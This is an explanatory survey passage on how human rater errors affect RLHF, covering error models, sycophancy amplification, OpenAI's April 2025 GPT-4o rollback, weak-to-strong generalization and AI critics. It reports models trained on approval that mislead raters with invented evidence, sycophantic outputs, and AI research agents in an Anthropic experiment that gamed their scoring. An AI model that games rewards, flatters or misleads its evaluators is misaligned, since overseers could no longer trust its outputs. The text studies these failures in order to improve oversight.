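The method fails when most raters make the same mistake, because it starts from their majority. Suppose four laypeople and a lawyer judge 100 answers. All five are right about 80 of them, but the other 20 each contain a convincing legal error that only the lawyer notices. The method estimates that the laypeople are always right and the lawyer is right only 80% of the time, when the reverse is true. Repeating the steps doesn't correct these estimates, but using gold labels to fix the correct judgments for some of the 20 would help.

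The method also gives each rater the same error rates for every subject, so a physicist who does well on physics questions keeps a high weight when judging answers about chemotherapy. A developer can estimate the rates separately by subject, but then has less data for each estimate. And because the method allows only one correct answer per item, it would treat the 40% of people for whom ibuprofen is dangerous as poor raters.

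### Modeling the cause of a mistake

The Dawid-Skene model estimates how often raters err, while other models are meant to represent why. The Bradley-Terry model is a simple model of error in which raters usually choose the answer they value more but sometimes slip, most often when they value the two almost equally. It handles repeated mistakes badly, because a rater who always falls for the same trick appears to have a strong preference.

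Style control already adds a term for a known bias such as length. A developer can also add one for each rater's reliability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βd + γz)))

Here d is how much more the rater values A, β is how closely the rater's choices follow d, and γz is the length term from style control. If β and γ are both zero, the rater chooses at random with even odds.

Researchers have built similar models of other mistakes. Owain Evans and colleagues estimated people's preferences together with their planning biases, such as overvaluing immediate rewards. A more flexible approach starts by assuming that people make only random errors, then uses data to learn how their actual decisions differ from that assumption.

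Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer models could fit the inconsistencies they found. But they argue that a single noise model blurs the distinction between responses with no preference behind them and preferences that depend on wording, and that the two need different treatment.

The formula also has the same weakness as style control. Some raters may really want longer answers, and the labels alone can't show whether length belongs in γz or in d.

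### Preferences or mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is a general one. They divide behavior into a reward function, which represents what a person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Many different pairs lead to exactly the same behavior. For a rater who always picks the answer with headings, they include:

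| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| Headings | Without mistakes |
| Accurate answers | By treating headings as a sign of accuracy |
| Answers without headings | By always picking what they want least |
| Nothing in particular | By habit |

Collecting more labels can't show which explanation of a rater's choices is correct, because every explanation predicts the same choices. Without further assumptions, a person's behavior is compatible with any reward function. An AI that acts on its best guess about the reward function could do at least half as badly as the worst possible policy.

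Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation, is not enough to identify what a rater wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the explanations in which the rater chooses perfectly, perversely or by habit are among the simplest. The realistic explanation is probably longer, since it has to describe when headings mislead people and by how much. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

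Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers need "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that these can't come from observation.

Some critics reply that the same argument would rule out success in physics. Physicists also have to divide what they observe into laws and starting conditions, and strange divisions would fit their data too, yet physics succeeds. But a strange division in physics can still predict events correctly, while an AI that wrongly divides behavior into wants and mistakes will pursue the wrong goals even if it predicts people perfectly.

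Another possible reply is to look inside the brain. Commenting on a post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of someone's brain would help. Byrnes expected Armstrong to say no, unless there was also a way to read beliefs, preferences and biases from the model. Someone would still have to decide which brain processes count as preferences and which as errors.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer a more hopeful reply. People regularly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so they must share some assumptions. A few of these assumptions, with enough data, might be sufficient.

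Developers already use gold labels to separate raters' mistakes from their preferences. If a developer asks which answer is more accurate and a rater picks one with a false deadline, the developer counts the choice as a mistake, and hardly anyone would object. Questions of tone or morality often have no gold label, but the developer can tell raters what they overlooked and ask again. If they change their minds, the first choice was probably a mistake, though this assumes that the better-informed choice is the one that should count.

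### Raters who use chatbots

These methods also assume that the rating came from the person the developer hired. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, draws on interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said other contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One of them called it common and said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

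None of this establishes how common the practice is. Cox also obtained internal instructions for the people who review contractors' work. The instructions call AI detection tools unreliable and forbid reviewers from using them. Reviewers must instead judge the overall pattern, and they must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide. Warning signs include repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work. An honest contractor with a formulaic style could show any of these signs, so a reviewer who relies on them will sometimes accuse the wrong person.

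Academic researchers also suspect that some crowdworkers use chatbots to write their answers. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a chatbot. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers miss some cases. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

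The most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. But a rater who only clicks on the better answer leaves no writing to examine. Some researchers block copy and paste, but that doesn't stop a rater from photographing the screen.

Raters who use chatbots can also score better on the usual measures of quality. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, AI models agreed with the study's other human annotators more than crowdworkers did. Raters who copy the same chatbot will agree with each other, repeat their choices fairly reliably and may do well on gold items, so Dawid-Skene will give them high weights. Yet five such raters provide little more information than the chatbot alone, and they share its errors.

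A developer can detect raters who use chatbots by including some gold items that popular chatbots get wrong but careful people get right. A rater who fails mainly on those items, and gives the same wrong answers as a chatbot, is probably using one. The developer has to replace the items as chatbots improve.

Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output, and doubted that it mattered because hundreds of other people were rating too. That's roughly true in a large pool. If one rater in 100 always picks the answer they think is worse, a 60/40 split becomes 59.8/40.2. But many specialist projects can afford only one rating per item, so a sabotaged label goes into training without any other ratings to offset it.

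## Training on flawed ratings

Some rating errors get past every check and reach the reward model. Training can then magnify them or filter them out. If raters slightly favor flattery, the trained chatbot can learn to flatter habitually. But the chatbot can also end up making fewer mistakes than its raters, even when they make many, if they still prefer the better answer more often than not.

### How optimization multiplies a preference

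Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate how far such a preference grows. They start from the last step of RLHF, with its penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training maximizes:

average reward − (1/β) × drift

Drift is the KL divergence, the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the trained chatbot's answers. β is the optimization strength. When β is higher, drift is penalized less, so training optimizes more strongly for reward.

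At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. That requires reward − (1/β) × ln(new / old) to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Training multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of β times its reward, then uses Z to rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a user states a false belief. The starting model flatters the user by agreeing in 30% of its answers and corrects the mistake in 70%. Raters prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(1.5), or 0.41. Each unit of optimization strength then multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5. At strength 1, the odds rise from 30:70 to 45:70, so 39.1% of answers are flattering. At strength 5, the odds are multiplied by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and 76.5% of answers are flattering.

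| Optimization strength | Flattering answers if raters prefer flattery 60/40 | Flattering answers if raters prefer correction 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 39.1% | 22.2% |
| 2 | 49.1% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 76.5% | 5.3% |

In the last column, raters choose wrongly 40% of the time, yet strong training leaves a chatbot that flatters only 5.3% of the time. By the same arithmetic, strong training magnifies an error that most raters make and largely removes one that only a minority make. Both columns assume that the reward model has learned the gap exactly and gives all answers of the same kind the same reward.

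Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly vanishes when the starting model almost always gives the same kind of answer. This is true in percentage points but not in relative terms. If only 1% of the starting model's answers flattered the user, strength 5 would raise the share to 7.1%, which is a gain of about 6 points instead of 46 but still makes flattery about seven times as common.

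Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the chatbot write several answers and returning the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N, depends only on the order of the scores. If every flattering answer scores even slightly above every correction, the user gets a correction only when all the answers are corrections. If each answer has a 30% chance of being flattering, a user whose chatbot writes four answers gets flattery 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴).

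### When a few answers score far too high

In practice, answers of the same kind get different rewards, and the highest rewards matter most because of the exponential. Suppose raters prefer corrections to ordinary flattery 60% of the time, but one flattering answer in 20 is so charming that raters prefer it to a correction 83% of the time. Raters still prefer corrections overall, about 58% of the time. The rewards are 0 for ordinary flattery, 0.41 for a correction and 2 for charming flattery.

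At strength 1, training reduces flattery from 30% to 27%. Flattery rises to 41% at strength 2 and 98% at strength 5, where nearly all of it is charming. A developer who checked the chatbot only after weak training would conclude that the ratings were good enough.

Researchers call this reward over-optimization, meaning that the reward keeps rising while the quality the developer cares about falls. The reward model may overrate answers because it has learned raters' tastes, as here, or because it makes mistakes on answers unlike any the raters saw. The drift penalty and fresh labels on the current model's answers both limit the damage. A developer can detect over-optimization by scoring the chatbot against gold labels at several points during training, and can stop when that score falls while the reward is still rising.

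Counting wins can also err in the other direction, by overstating raters' bias toward agreement. Suppose agreement beats correction 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten but loses 99 to 1 in the tenth. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, yet its average reward is lower because the one heavy loss outweighs the nine narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure raters' bias by averaging ln(P / (1 − P)) over pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer, where P is the chance that the agreeing one wins. When the Bradley-Terry model fits the choices, a positive average means that weak optimization will increase agreement.

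They also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the question rates the answers, since that person may share the misconception. They didn't test this, but it fits the earlier finding that Chatbot Arena visitors favored replies that took their side in quarrels. A developer could test it by having both the author of each question and a stranger rate the same answers.

### Penalizing agreement

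One remedy is to correct the reward itself. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest correction that stops flattery from growing, and find that it is a fixed penalty, λ, on every answer that endorses a false belief:

λ = (1/β) × ln(M₁ / M₀), or 0 if that is negative

M₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the first example above, M₁ / M₀ is 1.5^β, so λ is 0.41 at any strength. The penalty exactly cancels the gap, so 30% of answers still flatter the user. In the example with charming answers, λ is 0 at strength 1 but about 1.0 at strength 5, so a developer who changes the strength has to recalculate λ.

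Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the chatbots that flatter no more than the starting model, their penalty produces the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. That chatbot should therefore keep as much as possible of what it learned from the ratings about other qualities.

The penalty prevents flattery from increasing but doesn't remove what was there at the start. It also requires a program that recognizes when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. Users often only hint at what they believe, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from mild agreement. A chatbot under strong training may also learn to flatter in ways the program misses.

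Calculating a separate λ for each question would be impractical, so a developer would use one value for all questions. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward made best-of-N answers less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues did not train a chatbot with their own penalty, so they have not shown whether the minimal correction preserves more usefulness than a cruder one.

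Their experiments instead test the theory of amplification. They took factual questions with known answers and added a user's wrong guess, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" after the model had answered. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the facts. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average.

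The researchers got the two sets of answers by giving the model different instructions, so the agreeing answers may also have sounded warmer or more confident, which could explain part of the difference. The reward models were also small, at most about 7 billion parameters, and companies' private reward models may do better.

The second experiment is more convincing. The researchers split the questions by whether agreement or correction had scored higher, then applied best-of-N to a different chatbot. Choosing from more answers produced more sycophancy in the first group and less in the second. The same reward model can therefore magnify raters' errors on some questions and filter them out on others, and an average over all questions would hide both effects.

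### Raters approved more wrong answers

Models can please raters in ways other than flattery. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment to test whether ordinary training also makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program to solve a problem.

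The models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a reward model that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded the model if its program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. They based this rule on a pilot study in which raters wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule matched raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters matched each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

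The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) and ten students who knew Python. The raters had three minutes for a reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They judged answers to 250 questions per task, which took about 150 hours.

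| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

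Raters approved more answers, but the answers were hardly more correct. In the version trained on Chatbot Arena votes, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to a summary of the experiment in *The Policy Cliff* (2025). False approvals rose by 24.1 points in the first version of the reading task, where raters ended up wrong more than half the time, and by 18.3 points in programming.

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a difference in question difficulty can't explain the rise. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, because raters used the full three minutes on reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the version, made more mistakes after training, although the programming figure comes from only ten people.

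The trained models' wrong arguments were more consistent and used evidence that looked better, some of it invented. Their wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that raters wrote. Both changes make the usual shortcuts for checking an answer less reliable.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on the known answers instead of a stand-in for raters. Those models gave more correct answers, while raters' approval rose only slightly or fell. False approvals increased much less than in the main experiment. Because the training method was the same, the comparison suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the harm, though it covers only 160 of the 250 questions per task.

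*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating. In a marketplace scenario, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and misleading but technically true statements.

### The model that could not see the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind Wen and colleagues' experiment and found a serious problem in the reading task. The code cut each story to 482 tokens before giving it to the model in training, although the stories averaged about 5,000, and it gave the reward model no story at all. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

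Under those conditions, a model can't learn to answer correctly and a reward model can't detect whether its answers are correct, so training can only make the model's arguments sound better. When the critics reran the original setup, the reward rose, accuracy fell slightly, and the model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers.

They then repeated the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, but used a newer model, had it reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't fully explain the original result.

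In a reply included in Chandna and colleagues' article, Wen and colleagues said that popular training software often truncates text and that many companies can't afford to train on long documents. They also argued that hiding the story from the reward model was realistic, because people with little time can't check a long article either. The second argument is somewhat persuasive, since raters often lack information they need. But the raters in this experiment could at least search the passage, and few developers would knowingly train a model to answer questions about a document it can't read.

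The programming result is harder to dismiss. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. Even so, Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The weakness of the programming result is that the reward came from two automatic tests instead of human ratings.

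The critics also did not repeat the human part of the study. After their corrections, 28% of the reading answers were still wrong, and raters might have found those answers more convincing than the wrong answers from before training, which a higher accuracy score can't rule out. Settling this would require showing people the remaining wrong answers from the corrected version and counting how many they approve.

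The experiment shows that training on approval can make errors harder to catch when the reward can't detect correctness. It provides much less evidence about how often this happens in a well-run project.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback has misled people in real products, though they attribute this to users' ratings, which they distinguish from those of hired workers. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

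OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided the behavior was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

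The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In terms of the calculation above, the main signal rewarded flattery less than correction, and adding a signal that favored flattery could shrink or reverse that gap. OpenAI's account includes no test that removed only the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy is unknown.

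Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test against the old one also seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of those results and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem. It counted thumbs-up clicks and users' choices between replies, so it shared the bias of the signal OpenAI had just added to training. A developer needs at least one test that doesn't depend on whether people liked the answer, such as one that measures how often the model corrects a false statement.

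OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It could do so by collecting ratings after users know the outcome, but these come too slowly for an update that OpenAI tests and releases within weeks.

### What OpenAI changed afterward

OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over bad behavior even when A/B results look good. It said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and might let volunteers try some updates early.

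Three months later, OpenAI changed the training too. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. This resembles the agreement penalty, although the card doesn't give a formula. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real traffic, sycophantic responses became 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users.

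Those are large improvements, and the measurements on real traffic make them more credible. But OpenAI does not say whether the grader it used in training also produced the test scores. If it did, some of the measured gain could be flattery that the grader doesn't detect. An outside grader, or people judging a random sample, could check for that.

OpenAI also addressed a problem much like the one with the missing stories. It gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, for example because a tool was broken or an image was missing, and rewarded the model for admitting it couldn't finish. On a test that asks about missing images, 9% of the new model's responses were deceptive, compared with 87% for the older o3 model. This training avoids the rater's weakness because the developer removed the image and knows that any description of it is invented.

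OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduced a test for a related harm, emotional reliance on the chatbot. In February 2026 the company withdrew GPT-4o and four other older models from ChatGPT. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reported that GPT-4o still scored highest for sycophancy among OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026), which covers new default models for ChatGPT, describes long conversations with simulated users designed to provoke emotional reliance. The larger model followed OpenAI's policy in 96.1% of its messages and the previous default in 98.9%, rates that OpenAI considered comparable. The document has no section on sycophancy, so readers can't tell from it whether the gains from 2025 have lasted.

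### Learning from a weaker supervisor

The right-hand column of the first table showed a chatbot making fewer mistakes than its raters. Researchers hope to get the same benefit on tasks that are too hard for people. They call it weak-to-strong generalization when a capable model, the student, learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and ends up better at the task than the supervisor.

To study this before models outperform people at everything, researchers let a small AI model play the part of the human. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023, with small models supervising GPT-4, and found that students usually outperformed their supervisors. The standard measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

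PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score the student would reach if it learned from correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 81% and the ceiling is 90%, then the student has recovered 21 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, which is a PGR of 0.7. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

A student model can do better because it often already has the relevant knowledge. A large model trained on a lot of tenancy law needs the labels mainly to identify the task, which is spotting false legal claims. A few wrong labels don't fit any pattern, so the student may not learn from them.

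How many of the supervisor's mistakes the student can avoid learning depends on where they are. In the table below, the supervisor always gets 25% of the labels wrong. The student learns the most common label for each kind of question, and its accuracy ceiling is 100%.

| Where the supervisor makes mistakes | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| At random, on any question | 100% | 1 |
| Always on the same 10% of questions, and at random on one in six of the rest | 90% | 0.6 |
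| Always on the same 25% of questions | 75% | 0 |

In the last row, "what the supervisor would choose" predicts every label, while "what is legally correct" predicts only 75% of them. Training rewards a close fit to the labels, so it favors copying the supervisor's mistakes when the student can predict them. Training for longer on the same labels increases that risk. The developer can stop training early or give less weight to labels that contradict the student's confident predictions, but the second remedy backfires when those predictions are wrong.

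Models learning their supervisors' errors is a particular concern when the supervisors are human. People share many of the same mistakes, such as trusting a confident tone, and a language model that has read billions of words by people may predict those mistakes well. A small AI model's errors may be easier to ignore. If so, experiments that use a small model as the supervisor will look too encouraging.

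The highest recent score comes from an experiment in which AI models did the research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the student was an open model with 4 billion parameters and the supervisor had half a billion. Two human researchers spent seven days adapting four promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for another five days, sharing results on a forum, and reached 0.97. Their 800 hours of combined work cost about $18,000.

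| Test of the methods Claude found | Best method | Second-best method |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | PGR of 0.94 | PGR of 0.75 |
| Programming | PGR of 0.47 | Worse than before |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in Anthropic's own training system | No statistically significant gain | Not tried |

Claude had developed the methods on chat tasks, so the first two rows show how well they carried over to new subjects. Anthropic suggests that the result on Claude Sonnet 4 may have been disappointing because the company used a simple scoring method and tried only one idea. It also observes that the AI researchers tended to exploit quirks of the models and data they were given.

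Some of the models also cheated. On math problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right and had the student choose it, ignoring the supervisor. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. Anthropic disqualified these entries, which it could catch because people could still follow what the models had done.

A server gave the AI researchers the PGR of each method they tried, and calculating a PGR requires correct answers. A developer who uses weak-to-strong training because nobody can supply correct answers won't have such a server. They would have to choose a method on tasks that people can check and then use it on tasks that people can't. A method can do much worse on a different kind of task, as the fall in PGR from 0.97 on chat to 0.47 on programming shows, and the developer couldn't measure such a fall on tasks that nobody can check.

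## Helping raters find errors with smaller tasks and AI critiques

In weak-to-strong training, a developer accepts the supervisor's mistakes and relies on the student model not to learn them. A developer can also try to help raters make fewer mistakes by splitting the work into pieces that a person can judge or by having an AI model point out possible errors. Both methods rely on the assumption that checking something is easier than producing it.

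### When checking is easier than producing

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) uses a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as one of its tests. The puzzle is a list of conditions, such as "g is false, or f is true, or a is true", and the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. Nine variables have 512 possible combinations, and each extra variable doubles that number. But if a proposed solution makes g true and both f and a false, it is easy to see that it breaks the example condition.

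They give the question of how to solve climate change as an example where the premise may fail. To judge a proposed plan, the rater has to answer hard economic questions, which may require predicting the effects of climate change. These questions are as difficult as the original one.

Most answers fall between these cases. In the landlord example, if a critique gives the correct deadline and cites the law, a rater can check it in a few minutes. Confirming that the whole answer is free of errors takes much longer, because the rater has to check every claim. Critiques are therefore more useful for exposing bad answers than for proving that an answer is good.

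*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that judging a critique is easier than writing one, so people could supervise difficult work by judging critiques of critiques. It reports experiments with human raters that support this. On a question like the climate plan, though, each new layer of critique could be as hard to judge as the one below.

### How OpenAI divided up books

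Splitting a task into parts is called decomposition. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used it at OpenAI to train a model to summarize books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words:

1. A program cuts the book into short passages.
2. The model summarizes each passage. Raters first write example summaries for it to imitate, and later compare two of its summaries and choose the better one.
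3. The program joins a group of these summaries, typically 10 to 13, and the model summarizes the result. Raters again write examples or compare two versions, but they read only the joined summaries.
4. The process repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

From step 3 onward, nobody needs to read any of the novel. The researchers estimated that having raters read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per label.

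To test the finished model, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated its summaries on a seven-point scale. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but the model's were much worse on average. They often read like lists of events. The model's summaries of whole books also scored well below its summaries at individual steps, because each step added errors.

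Suppose each round of summarizing keeps 90% of the important points. A very long book needs about four rounds, so the final summary keeps only 66% of the book's important points (0.9⁴). But the rater who judges the last round compares the summary only with the previous round's summaries, and so sees a loss of 10%.

Some errors come from the way the book is divided. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A rater with the same passage could easily make the same mistake. Dividing the book can also hide a slow buildup of resentment if each sign of it is too minor to include in a summary. But a person who doubts a statement in the final summary can trace it back through the earlier summaries to the original text.

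The 2021 model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so it needed short passages as much as the raters did. Newer models can read a whole book at once, but people still read at the same speed.

### Dividing up decisions before the work begins

Recent work applies decomposition to programming, where an AI agent may write thousands of lines of code from one short request. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) ask for people's judgment before the agent writes any code. Their system divides a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" into a tree of small decisions. At each one, the user picks or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system uses the answers to revise the remaining questions and then writes a detailed requirements document for the agent to follow.

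The researchers tested this on 37 websites. One AI model played a non-expert user who wanted each site, and another measured what share of the site's actual requirements appeared in the document.

| Model writing the document | No questions | Open-ended conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

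The "54% improvement" in the paper's abstract is Gemini's relative gain over open-ended conversation, from 35.9% to 55.4%. Gemini did worse with conversation than with no questions. Compared with no questions, the tree added 9 percentage points for Gemini, 19 for GPT-5 and 2 for Claude.

The simulated users also had an advantage because the researchers had given them the site's full requirements. Someone planning their first website may not know what they want until they see it. The main test had only one real user, a non-expert who worked through ten cases with GPT-5, and the documents improved as that person answered more questions. Zhou and colleagues warn that an early misunderstanding can steer later questions, which is another way small errors can accumulate.

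### Critiques that the rater can accept or reject

A developer can also leave the task whole and give the rater a critique, which is a list of the answer's flaws written by a model called a critic. Saunders and colleagues trained an early critic at OpenAI to imitate human-written critiques of summaries. Raters then looked for flaws in summaries of longer texts, with no time limit. Half of the time, they also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, sorted by its estimate of how helpful each was. They could adopt a critique with one click and edit it, or ignore it.

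The researchers had asked people to plant a subtle flaw in some of the summaries and describe it. These writers later checked whether the raters had found the flaw and judged whether the raters' other criticisms were valid.

| Measure | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

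The critic helped raters find considerably more of the planted flaws, but they still missed more than half. Raters also wrote more criticisms in total, and because the share of valid ones hardly changed, the number of invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

The experiment counted flaws but did not measure whether raters choose the better of two answers. Saunders and colleagues had first tried a comparison task but found it harder to work with. Their models could also often detect that a summary was poor without producing a critique that explained why. Larger models did not clearly narrow this gap, so a critic may leave out some problems it can detect.

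### CriticGPT and its invented bugs

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. They used RLHF, but with raters judging critiques instead of answers:

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote, inserts a subtle bug and describes it. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
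2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description. The contractor rates whether each critique catches the planted bug, misses any other serious problem, contains a trivial complaint or invents a problem, and also gives it an overall score.
3. The overall scores train a reward model, which in turn trains the critic.

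The planted bug gives raters something definite to look for. They agreed much more often about whether a critique had caught it than about which critique was better overall. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

In the main experiment, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code, usually for about 50 minutes per example. Some started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in, which they could keep, edit or delete. Other contractors compared the resulting critiques without knowing their source.

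CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors working alone. On bugs that ChatGPT had made naturally, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time. They preferred critiques by contractors working with CriticGPT to those by contractors alone 60% of the time. So adding a person didn't make critiques more popular than CriticGPT's own. Contractors working with CriticGPT did invent fewer bugs and make fewer trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone, though contractors working alone invented the fewest bugs.

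When a critic made more claims, it caught more real bugs but also invented more. The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining the critic. They had it write 28 versions of a critique and chose the one with the highest reward plus a bonus for each passage of code it commented on. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that reported more real bugs and more invented ones. The researchers say they don't know which balance is best for training.

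They also tried the critic on answers from ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of that difference arises because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some raters may have simply believed the critique.

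An experiment in the appendix measured rater accuracy more directly. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. The critic did not significantly improve their accuracy. McAleese and colleagues suspect that it had too little computing power, since finding a correct solution had taken many attempts and the critic got only one. Still, the result means that finding more bugs doesn't guarantee better preference labels. The researchers also never trained a model on labels made with the critic's help, so they couldn't show that such a model would write better code.

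### Newer critics

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI critic, a code reviewer built into the company's Codex programming models. It can search a project's other files and run the code, and GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had those abilities. OpenAI chose to let the reviewer miss some real bugs to reduce false alarms, because people stop using a reviewer that wastes their time.

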